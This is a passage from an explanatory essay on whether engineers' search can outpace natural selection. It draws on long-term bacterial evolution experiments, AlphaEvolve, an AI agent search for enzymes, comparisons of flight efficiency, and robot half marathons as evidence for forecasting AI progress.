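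*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) supports the main finding, but by a small margin. It fitted both kinds of curve to the individual measurements for all 12 populations, and the power law had an R² of 0.701 against 0.682 for the hyperbola. The power law fitted better under both definitions of fitness used. This power law has a slightly different form from the original. The two give nearly the same fitness at 50,000 generations, 1.73 and 1.70, but at a billion generations the new one gives about 15 and the original 4.3. The data are good evidence against a fitness ceiling close to the present level, but they can't rule out a higher one, and there must be some minimum time in which a cell can copy itself.

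The shape of the curve is also weak evidence about why progress slows. According to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), it barely distinguishes between rival explanations, including some in which mutations don't affect one another at all. Direct measurements are more informative. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues inserted pieces of DNA throughout the genomes of the ancestor and its descendants and measured the effects. In one population, the share of insertions that were beneficial fell from 6.8% in the ancestor to 4.3% after 2,000 generations and 3.2% after 15,000.

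The supply of helpful mutations shrank but didn't run out, because new ones kept replacing old ones. Only 5.9% of the insertions that had helped the ancestor still helped at generation 2,000, and most of the insertions that helped at generation 2,000 would have been useless or harmful in the ancestor. Each improvement changes which other mutations are helpful, so some improvements have to come in order, no matter how many bacteria are searching.

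The best-known example involves citrate, which has been in every flask from the start but which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Each population has had billions of mutations, according to Lenski's slides for a talk at KITP, a physics institute in California. Yet only one of the 12 evolved the ability to use citrate, after about 31,000 generations. Zachary Blount and colleagues (2008) restarted that population from samples frozen at different times. The ability evolved again only from samples frozen at generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely.

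The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a broader search helps. Three of the nine populations measured in 2015 had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the normal level. They were fitter than the other six, but populations typically differed by only several percent. More mutations include more harmful ones, so this isn't a pure test of breadth, but it gives little reason to think that quality rises in proportion to the number of trials. One of the other six populations had the lowest fitness and the smallest recent gains. Lenski and colleagues think it had in some sense got stuck, much as Hillis's simulated sorting networks did.

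The best variant also doesn't always take over. In Lenski's experiment, branches with different mutations often coexisted for long periods, although his team had expected each beneficial mutation to drive its competitors extinct. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* tested five common early mutations from the experiment and found that each one's advantage depends on how common it is. The fixation formulas assume a constant s, so a variant whose advantage shrinks as it spreads will take longer to reach fixation than they predict, and may never reach it.

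Artem Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) proves that on some fitness landscapes a population can't reach even a local maximum in any feasible time, so it might keep improving even in a constant environment. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, this holds for every possible evolutionary process on the hardest landscapes. On such landscapes the advantage of the best nearby mutants has to shrink slowly, in a way that fits the power law in Lenski's experiment.

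Nobody knows how common these landscapes are in nature, or whether brains evolved on one. If they did, brains may not have reached even a local maximum despite evolution's long search, and better designs may be only a few changes away.

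## What engineers' search can do that selection cannot

Unlike natural selection, engineers can reject most bad designs without building them, and they can work for years on a design that will be useful only when it is complete. The parallel-search argument assumes that a search with more trials finds better designs, which would be reasonable if engineers and natural selection chose their trials in the same way.

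### Foresight and borrowed parts

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the freely rotating wheel as an example of what foresight adds. Wheels are efficient, and a tiny one turns inside ATP synthase, the molecule that makes most of a cell's fuel. Yet evolution has produced freely rotating parts only a handful of times, and no known animal rolls on wheels. Selection favours only changes that help now, and a half-evolved wheel, still joined to the body by blood vessels and nerves, would probably be worse than a leg.

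Biologists picture this problem as a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill, so a population on a low hill rarely crosses the valley to a higher one. Engineers can cross if someone funds a new design while it is still worse than the old one. In 1975 Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera that took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture of 0.01 megapixels. Film stayed better for most purposes for decades, but companies kept working on digital cameras, partly because they expected the sensors to improve. Evolution can sometimes cross valleys too, because a duplicated gene can change while the original keeps working, and chance can carry a small population through a shallow valley.

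Engineers can also take a part from one design and put it in an unrelated one. Microbes often acquire genes from distant relatives, but animals rarely do, so bats had to evolve wings of skin even though birds already had feathers. By contrast, chips that Nvidia designed for video games became the standard hardware for training neural networks.

Engineers can borrow a part more easily when they understand it. In *Technology Design or Evolution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson argues that engineers can reuse designed parts for this reason, whereas evolved systems are hard to take apart. For example, Hillis's simulated evolution produced a program that sorted numbers well, but how it worked was a mystery. Engineers lose much of this advantage with modern AI, because they train neural networks instead of designing them in detail and understand the results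 poorly.

### The detour of the laryngeal nerve

An engineer can abandon a layout and start afresh, but a lineage has to modify the bodies it already has. The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the larynx (voice box), is a well-known result of this constraint. On the left side it branches off a larger nerve in the chest, loops under the aorta and runs back up the neck. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long.

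In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short route to the gills, passing behind an artery. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery dragged the nerve along. Each extra centimetre did little harm, but moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a large change to the embryo.

The best defence of this layout is that the nerve also sends branches to the windpipe, the gullet and the nerves around the heart along the way. Its path also follows from how the main arteries form in the embryo, and changing that process could do more harm than the detour does.

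In fewer than 1% of people, the right recurrent laryngeal nerve runs directly to the larynx instead of looping around an artery. These people usually speak and swallow normally, so the detour is unnecessary, at least on that side. But the direct route appears when the artery has developed in the wrong place, usually behind the gullet, where it occasionally makes swallowing difficult. Selection is therefore unlikely to favour the shorter nerve, because it comes with a misplaced artery.

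The nerve shows that a very long search can leave an obvious inefficiency in place. It is much weaker evidence about the brain, because selection removes mistakes that greatly reduce fitness more reliably than those that reduce it slightly.

### Gradients

Engineers who train neural networks have another advantage. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts to reduce a measured error. The gradient lists how fast the error would change with each parameter. A training step changes them all at once:

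new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates the whole gradient using about twice as much computation as running the network once. This ratio stays roughly the same however many parameters the network has.

Random mutation improves a network far less per trial than following the gradient does. In a network with N parameters, a small random change typically alters the error by only about 1/√N as much as a change of the same size along the gradient, and half of random changes increase the error. With a billion parameters, that fraction is about 1/32,000. The best of a million random changes reduces the error by about 1/6,500 as much as the gradient step. The best of a trillion reduces it by about 1/4,500 as much, which is less than 1.5 times the improvement for a million times as many trials.

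A sexual population does better than this simple model. Selection shifts the frequencies of many gene variants at once, roughly in the direction that raises average fitness, although births and deaths make each shift very noisy. Gradients work only for quantities that engineers can adjust smoothly, and not for changes such as replacing a leg with a wheel.

### Selection's advantages

Natural selection tests whole organisms in the real world, where they have to cope with weather, disease and predators together, while an engineer's test may leave out something important. Selection also doesn't depend on a theory of why a design works, so it can produce designs that rely on effects an engineer would ignore.

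In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial selection to find a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He scored every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. After several thousand generations, the winning circuit did the job with surprisingly few components and no clock. Some components had no visible connection to the output, but the circuit worked less well without them. It also worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip. His circuit suggests that evolved systems, which Jurvetson describes as robust, are robust mainly to conditions that selection has already tested.

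Engineers can also use some of what evolution has produced over billions of years. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) gives several examples from biotechnology. Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences, came from bacterial immune systems. The enzyme behind PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, came from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring.

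Yudkowsky accepts that evolution has a large head start, but expects engineers to find each stage easier than selection did. If they took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an early human species, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.

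This argument assumes that the steps that were hardest for selection are also hardest for engineers. Yudkowsky admits that the two could differ, though he thinks it unlikely. AI has acquired its abilities in a very different order from animals. A computer beat the world chess champion long before robots could walk reliably over rough ground. How long a step took evolution is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take engineers.

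### Breadth and serial depth

A wide search helps most when its trials don't depend on one another. When each step has to build on the last, the number of sequential steps limits how much running more trials in parallel can achieve. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also notes that Intel hadn't doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, which suggests that the company expected later discoveries to depend on earlier ones.

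He uses serial depth to explain why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Selection on intelligence may have become much stronger in our ancestors, perhaps a thousand times stronger. But new brain parts that depend on one another have to evolve largely in order, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees.

Computers can perform far more steps in sequence than evolution has. Yudkowsky estimates that our line of descent since the first complex animals is between 100 million and 100 billion generations long. A single processor from 2013 could perform about 100 trillion sequential steps in a day. The comparison overstates the processor's advantage, since one multiplication achieves much less than one generation of selection, but it shows that long sequences of steps are not unique to evolution.

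Yudkowsky's main example of breadth is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. The team played far better than its best members could have individually, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimates that the voters had about 10,000 times as many synapses, or connections between neurons, as Kasparov.

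Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, while the team couldn't see his thoughts. He concedes that this substantially weakens the evidence. The game also tested how well people combine their ideas through discussion and voting. Natural selection involves neither, so the game is better evidence about large engineering teams than about evolution.

In *New report*, Yudkowsky guesses that groups of up to five people gain almost in proportion to their size, while groups of a hundred or more gain far less. A reader replied that a new player on a team of 5,000 would mostly consider moves that someone else had already examined. Evolution similarly wastes trials when the same mutation arises repeatedly or a useful one disappears by chance.

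### Amdahl's law for a search

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding cores to a chip, also limits the gain from adding workers to a search. If n workers can share 95% of the job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/n)

| Workers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 1 million | just under 20 |

As the number of workers n grows, the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/0.05 = 20. Going from 1,000 workers to a million makes the job only 2% faster.

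Further gains have to come from shortening the sequence or speeding up its steps, and engineers can do both. When a car company finds a better part, it can put it in every new car within a few years, while a helpful gene variant often needs hundreds of generations to spread. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a car industry in which each 2% improvement to the engine had only a 4% chance of being adopted and took a thousand generations to adopt.

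### Evolutionary search in engineering

Engineers can also copy evolution's parallel search. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which combines a large language model with selection among computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A person supplies instructions, a program to start from and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. The system then repeats these steps:

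1. It selects earlier programs from a database.
2. A language model rewrites part of their code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best correct programs go into the database.

The system can divide the database into separate populations, or islands, which helps keep one good program's near-copies from taking over. It can also reserve places for programs of different lengths or levels of complexity.

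AlphaEvolve differs from natural selection mainly in its mutations, which a language model proposes. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) essentially asks the model for a change that improves the score. But the model has learned from a vast amount of human code, so it can propose a technique from an unrelated field or change several lines that have to change together. AlphaEvolve therefore combines selection with some of the engineers' advantages. It is also useful where gradients aren't available, as with code, which can't be adjusted smoothly.

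AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems, and set a new record on about 20%, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026). For one record, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve's scheduling method recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and that a faster routine cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. These gains are small, but expert engineers had already worked hard to improve the same systems.

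Other groups soon built on the method. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source version to study how many ones fit in a grid of zeros and ones without creating a forbidden pattern. CodeEvolve, another open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems.

Some later work tries to get more from each trial. *GoalEvolve* (2026) describes how one successor, ShinkaEvolve, filters out candidates that are too similar to earlier ones. *AgentDiscover* (2026) replaces the fixed search procedure with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. The agent decides which past attempts to study and what to try next, while a separate program still scores the results.

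*The Little Scientist* contrasts evolutionary search, which is easy to run in parallel, with a method in which an agent predicts why a change should help and then learns from the result, so each step has to wait for the previous one. The method's designers accept a narrower search because they expect the agent to learn more from each trial.

### Anthropic's search of DNA databases

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the results of a search for new enzymes by about 950 AI agents. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the procedure. The agents were all asked to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new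 tasks as they went.

In 21.5 hours the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. One report described a long series of repeats that an agent found while reading the raw DNA near an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

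How much people guided this work is disputed. Anthropic says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as crediting the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. Anthropic's technical report says that the search ran without human intervention, but that its authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

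Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and shared unpublished findings with Claude. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. His main question is whether Claude reached its result by its own reasoning or partly from his team's work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

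Even by Anthropic's account, the agents searched through what evolution had already produced, so the result shows how quickly they can find an evolved design but not how well they can invent one. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some biologists also doubt that it counts as a discovery. They argue that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

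### Where experiments are still slow

Finding out what the enzyme does requires laboratory experiments, and at Anthropic, people do all of them. The computer search took less than a day, but in early October the system's function was still unknown, and the company hadn't shown that the enzyme was active.

Protein design has a similar bottleneck. Engineers used to spend months per target designing a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude worked on the problem in a 48-hour session with up to 12,500 hours of GPU time, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, more than 20% of the designs attached to their targets, but the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across targets. Engineers therefore still need to test designs in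 the laboratory to find out which ones work.

Suppose a project needs ten weeks of design and five weeks of laboratory tests. If AI cuts the design time to two days, the project goes almost three times as fast. Speeding up design further would make almost no difference, because the tests still take five weeks.

Yudkowsky names particle physics and astronomy as fields where faster thinking would help little, because researchers already wait for accelerators and telescopes. He puts mathematics at the other extreme and argues that most fields are closer to it. His evidence is that most laboratories shut overnight, so their progress must be limited mainly by their researchers. Overnight closing is weak evidence about biology, because cells keep growing in incubators after researchers go home.

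He also raises the possibility that computers could replace many experiments by predicting how proteins fold, and that molecular machines would follow soon after. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods, but general-purpose molecular factories have not followed. AlphaFold was also trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent half a century measuring.

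Much AI research avoids this bottleneck because its experiments run on computers, although a large training run can still take months and new chips have to be made in a factory. Robot engineers can run some of their tests on computers too. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots in parallel. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20, and the resulting controller also worked on a real robot. This was possible because engineers can simulate a robot's legs accurately, whereas nobody can yet simulate a whole cell well enough to find out what an unknown enzyme does in it.

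## Evolved and engineered machines compared: flying and running

Evolution and engineers have both produced machines that fly and run, so we can compare their best designs. AI Impacts planned to make such comparisons for many tasks to learn what to expect from AI. It wanted to find out how long engineers took to match evolution at each task. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidates, from hovering to pumping blood. The project had no overall results then, but a detailed study of flight followed a year later.

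### The energy cost of flying

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals and nine aircraft on two measures. The first is the distance flown per kilojoule (about a quarter of a food calorie). The second multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, so that moving a heavier body counts for more.

AI Impacts picked the examples informally. It started with a jumbo jet and two animals known for long flights, then looked for especially efficient machines. Where more than one input was reasonable, such as an aircraft's weight at take-off or at landing, it usually calculated a best and a worst score. The table gives the averages for some of the flyers, including the Zephyr S, which AI Impacts added later.

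| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Vickers Vimy, a biplane bomber | 0.17 | 0.038 |
| P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter | 0.38 | 0.083 |
| Gossamer Albatross, powered by its pilot's legs | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aircraft | 0.12 | 32 |
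| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 111.7 | 1,490 |

In 2020 the albatross led on the measure that includes mass, with a score of 1.4 to 3.0. The best machine was the Boeing 747, at 0.39 to 0.83, so the bird was between 1.7 and 7.7 times as efficient. In October 2022 AI Impacts added Airbus's Zephyr S, which scored about 50 times the albatross's average, and changed its conclusion to say that engineers beat evolution on this measure.

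### What the Zephyr's score leaves out

A short calculation shows that the Zephyr's score can't include all the energy it used. In level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight, mg, where m is its mass and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Drag is smaller than lift by a factor R, the lift-to-drag ratio, so covering a distance d takes mgd/R of work. If the aircraft turns a share η of its energy E into this work, then

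md/E = ηR/g

The left side is AI Impacts' measure. For the Zephyr, ηR would have to be 111.7 × 9.81, or about 1,100, which implies that a force equal to the weight of an egg could keep the 75-kilogram aircraft moving. But η can't exceed 1 and the best gliders have an R of about 70, so the score is at least 15 times too high to include all the energy used.

Most of the missing energy is sunlight. AI Impacts says its scores leave out the energy that flyers gain from their surroundings, which is sunlight for the Zephyr and moving air for the albatross and the butterfly. If the Zephyr has an R of 30 and turns 80% of its electricity into thrust, both plausible round figures, its score falls to about 2.4, almost the same as the albatross's.

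The albatross's score also leaves out the energy the bird takes from the wind. The score implies an ηR of about 22, but an albatross has an R of roughly 20, and muscle turns only about 30% of its energy into movement. A bird that relied on its muscles alone would score about 0.6, the same as the 747. Albatrosses gain the extra energy by dynamic soaring, which means moving between slow air near the waves and faster wind above.

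Leaving out wind and sunlight makes sense if we want to know how much food or fuel a flyer needs. By that measure, birds and engineers deserve credit for collecting energy from their surroundings. But a solar aircraft uses almost no fuel, so dividing by its fuel use can give almost any score. The 50-fold lead that AI Impacts reports reflects the Zephyr's use of sunlight and is very weak evidence of how well engineers design aircraft.

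The formula also shows how much the scores could still improve. An aircraft with an R of 70 that turned 90% of its energy into thrust would score 6.4, about three times the albatross's average and ten times the 747's. In 2020 AI Impacts guessed that a determined effort to raise these scores wouldn't achieve much more, because the scores were all fairly close together. The physics supports this guess, although the Zephyr seemed to refute it.

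On the other measure, distance alone, animals are far ahead. A monarch butterfly flies between 100 and 600 kilometres per kilojoule. That is 3,000 to 20,000 times as far as the best machine in 2020, the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. The Zephyr cut the gap to about 200 times, but only because the comparison excludes the solar energy it uses. If sunlight were included, the round figures above would give the Zephyr about 33 metres per kilojoule, hardly more than the model aircraft.

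A flyer does well on this measure mostly by being small. The butterfly weighs about 0.6 grams and a loaded 747 nearly 400 tonnes. The 747 is about three times as efficient as the butterfly at moving mass, but no aircraft comes close to the butterfly at getting anything at all across a continent on a drop of fuel.

AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence about the best that evolution or engineers could do. The study covers few flyers, and none of them was optimized only for efficiency. The Gossamer Albatross had to carry a person, for example, and an albatross's body has to do much besides fly.

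### Flight came before efficiency

The Wright Flyer of 1903, the oldest aircraft in the table, is the most useful one for judging the parallel-search argument. It flew even though it scored only about a fiftieth as much as an albatross, or a fourteenth as much as an albatross without help from the wind. The 747-400 entered service 86 years later with a score about 15 times the Flyer's, so efficiency doubled roughly every 22 years. A forecast that powered flight would arrive only once aircraft were as efficient as birds would have been wrong by most of a century.

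In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this history against a common argument that human-level AI must be far away because brains are complex, mysterious and efficient, and evolution took a very long time to make them so.

Kokotajlo imagines the same reasoning in the late 1800s. Birds could soar for long distances without flapping and steer without crashing, and nobody knew how. A forecaster could have ignored this and assumed that inventors would work out the rest within a few years of engines matching bird muscle in power for their weight. Kokotajlo guessed that this forecast would have been right, then had an assistant collect figures for early engines. The engines matched bird muscle at about the time of the Wright brothers' first flight.

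The reason is that power can make up for poor design. To fly at speed v, an aircraft needs an engine with power

P = mgv / (ηR)

where η is now the share of the engine's output that the propeller turns into useful work. If a clumsy design halves R, an engine with twice the power can still keep the aircraft up, as long as the engine isn't much heavier. Kokotajlo argues that extra power also makes the search for a design easier, because more designs will work. With engines 100 times as powerful for their weight, inventors could have used extremely simple and wasteful ones.

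He illustrated this with a U-shaped craft that had a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. He later conceded that the low centre of gravity wouldn't keep it stable. The mistake doesn't affect the general point about power, but it shows that a powerful engine doesn't solve the problem of control.

He then applies the argument to brains. Suppose a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain could do everything a brain does. Evolution would still have produced small, intricate brains, because an animal with a brain ten times as large would need far more food and be harder to give birth to. It would also have favoured built-in instincts over a childhood ten times as long, since young animals often get eaten. We would see efficient, complicated brains whether or not a simpler design works, so seeing them is no evidence either way.

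Kokotajlo thinks a better argument that AI is far off would have to show that AI needs some particular property of brains, and that engineers won't achieve it soon after they have enough computing power. His example is learning from little data. An AI that has to run a company or lead an army can't make thousands of damaging mistakes first, and researchers had tried for decades to make machines learn as quickly as people. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but wasn't persuaded, because he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about energy efficiency or flight control.

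### How much one invention can show

Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence about AI and would like to see more cases. He also lists problems with his data. His assistant couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. The figure for bird muscle comes from a single species, though he thinks doubling or halving it would make little difference.

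The history of flight also contains awkward cases for Kokotajlo, who thinks insight and experiment decided who would invent flight but not in which decade. In late 1903 the American scientist Samuel Langley twice tried to launch a piloted aircraft over the Potomac River. It fell into the water both times, even though its engine had about four times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine. Langley's failure is consistent with Kokotajlo's view, since the Wrights flew nine days after his second attempt. But they had already spent years on gliders learning how to control an aircraft, and without that work a good engine was useless.

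The Gossamer Albatross is a more serious problem for the idea that matching the power of bird muscle was a natural threshold for flight. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled it across the English Channel, although Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle has only about a tenth of the power of bird muscle for its weight. Light materials and careful aerodynamics made up the difference. If inventors had had them in 1850, people might have flown long before engines matched birds. Engines happened to become good enough for the designs of the time when they matched bird muscle, and better designs would have lowered the power required.

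This makes it hard to apply the lesson to a machine nobody has built yet. Kokotajlo suggests that network size and the amount of training are AI's equivalents of engine power. But even when researchers have picked the right quantities, working out the remaining details can take much longer than a few years. There is still no fusion power station, although physicists have known since the 1950s how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long they must confine it, to produce more energy than it uses.

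Flight may also be an unusually easy problem. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, while human-level intelligence has evolved only once. This is weak evidence, because what was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. But it's another reason not to rely on flight as the only precedent.

A fairly modest conclusion survives these objections. The efficiency of an evolved design is weak evidence of how hard it is to achieve the same basic function by other means, but it is still a good reason to expect that engineers will struggle to match that efficiency.

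### Better parts, worse runners

For years, running robots had better parts than animals but did not run better. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why in *Why animals can outrun robots*. They first compared whole runners and found that animals were ahead in range (how far a runner can go on its own), agility (how well it can speed up, jump and turn) and robustness (how well it keeps these abilities when its body or surroundings change).

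The robot with the longest range was Ranger, which walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one battery charge. It used half as much energy per kilogram and kilometre as a walking person. But a person of average build carries enough fat to keep walking long after a battery like Ranger's runs out, and a small rock could have tripped the robot. Robots also coped badly with extra loads and damage, whereas a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, and many lizards and insects can still run away after shedding a tail or leg to distract a predator.

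Burden and colleagues then divided runners into five subsystems and compared the animal and robot versions of each. They counted only technologies that animals or self-contained robots already use for running, which excluded spider silk and nuclear reactors.

| Subsystem | Where biology leads | Where engineering leads |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat stores 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and a petrol tank refills about ten times as fast as an animal can digest food |
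| Frame | Bone has a fine structure that resists cracks | Carbon fibre is about ten times as strong as bone for its weight and 3 to 5 times as stiff |
| Actuation (muscles and motors) | Muscle gives 2 to 5 times as much turning force per kilogram as a motor without gears | Motors reach at least ten times the power per kilogram and can be over 90% efficient, against about 30% for most muscle |
| Sensing | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors | Strain gauges detect far smaller changes |
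| Control | Brains have vastly more neurons and connections | Signals in a network cable have less than a thousandth of the delay of signals in nerves |

Some of biology's advantages over machines are smaller than they look. Gears can remove muscle's advantage in turning force, at least in vertebrate-sized robots. Nobody knows how much brain running needs, since some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons. Machines do worse at insect size, where motors are hard to make and the small crystal-based actuators used instead are weaker than muscle.

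Fat is the clearest exception to the general pattern, and it largely explains why animals have greater range. But Burden and colleagues don't think differences in parts explain most of the gap. They ask readers to imagine a cyborg built from the best parts of both animals and machines, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, fast cables and an enormous neural network. They suspect engineers couldn't make it run with an animal's agility and robustness, even in a simulation where nothing broke. They conclude by elimination that engineers' main problem is integrating good parts into a good whole.

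They give four reasons why integration is hard. Engineers have no agreed way to measure agility or robustness, so they can't improve them systematically. Improving one part can make another worse, as when a bigger battery adds weight that the legs have to carry. Parts also behave in new ways when connected, for better or worse, and engineers often find out how only by building the machine. Finally, there are too many combinations to try. A robot with 20 design choices and ten options for each has 10<sup>20</sup> possible designs, and testing a million a second would take about three million years.

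The cyborg is a thought experiment, so its result is only an informed guess. The argument by elimination also depends on the list of parts being complete. A better control program would count as integration on this account, but it could equally be a missing part. Still, the finding counts against the expectation that machines will match animals as soon as their components do. Motors passed muscle in power for their weight long before 2024, and by Kokotajlo's rule good running robots should have followed within a few years.

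Running supports the parallel-search argument better than flying does. Natural selection acts on whole animals, so we would expect it to produce parts that work well together even when each part is mediocre. Burden and colleagues estimate that, along a single lineage, there have been between 1,000 and 10 million times as many generations of animals as of robots. This head start makes them optimistic, because it means robots have improved far faster. Engineers can copy an advance from one robot to another, and robots can share what they learn in simulation. To keep the number of combinations manageable, Burden and colleagues suggest perfecting small groups of parts, such as a joint with its own motor, spring and sensors, before building whole robots from them.

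### The Beijing half marathons

Robots then became much faster on roads. On 19 April 2025, Beijing held the first half marathon (21.1 kilometres) for humanoid robots. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, a time a moderately fit person could beat. Only six of the 21 robots finished, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026).

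A year later, a robot called Lightning won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds, set by Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in Lisbon six weeks earlier. Lightning averaged 25 kilometres an hour, more than three times the speed of the previous winner. Another gain of that size would mean running at 80 kilometres an hour, so progress at this rate can't last long.

Honor, a Chinese phone company that had only recently entered robotics, made Lightning. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that its engineers modelled the robot on outstanding human athletes, with legs about 95 centimetres long, and gave it liquid cooling. A second Honor robot, which was remote-controlled, finished sooner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 to encourage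 autonomy, so its official time was about 57 minutes and 59 seconds, slightly slower than Kiplimo's record.

Most of the field did much worse. More than 100 teams entered, and about 40% of them used robots that steered themselves. The completion rate was just over 45%, up from around 30% in 2025, according to Liu and Hu (2026) in *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids*, although The Next Web described failures as exceptions. Even Lightning hit a barricade near the end and fell, and staff had to help it up.

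Experts disagree about how much the winning time means. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks calls the race "just a stupid publicity stunt". He argues that people see a robot do one thing well and wrongly assume it has the general abilities of a person who could do the same. Alan Fern, who trains walking robots at Oregon State University, sees no scientific advance in how the robots walk and attributes the improvement to ordinary engineering and investment.

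Fern's account fits the idea that integration was the problem. His team's robot, Cassie, ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021 after learning to run in simulation, so the basic method was already five years old. According to Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, motors could already power fast running over short distances but overheated over long ones. Honor also put large motors at the hips and knees and kept the shins and feet light, because a heavy foot wastes energy each time it hits the ground. None of this required a new kind of part. The resulting body is specialised, with small arms that mainly help it balance.

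The race also weakens the 2024 claim by Burden and colleagues that animals were still faster than robots at every size. People are no longer faster than robots over a half marathon on a road, or in a sprint. Walia (2026), in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, reports that Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in under nine seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. But people are slow runners by animal standards. An ostrich, which also runs on two legs, can reach about 70 kilometres an hour, and a pronghorn antelope can sustain about 65 for ten minutes.

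### Batteries and a mapped road

Robots could change batteries during the race, so it didn't test range in Burden and colleagues' sense. Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025) explains that organisers advised teams to finish with one robot and one battery, but allowed battery changes because running fast uses so much power. They stocked aid stations with batteries and tools, and teams could also bring in a replacement robot.

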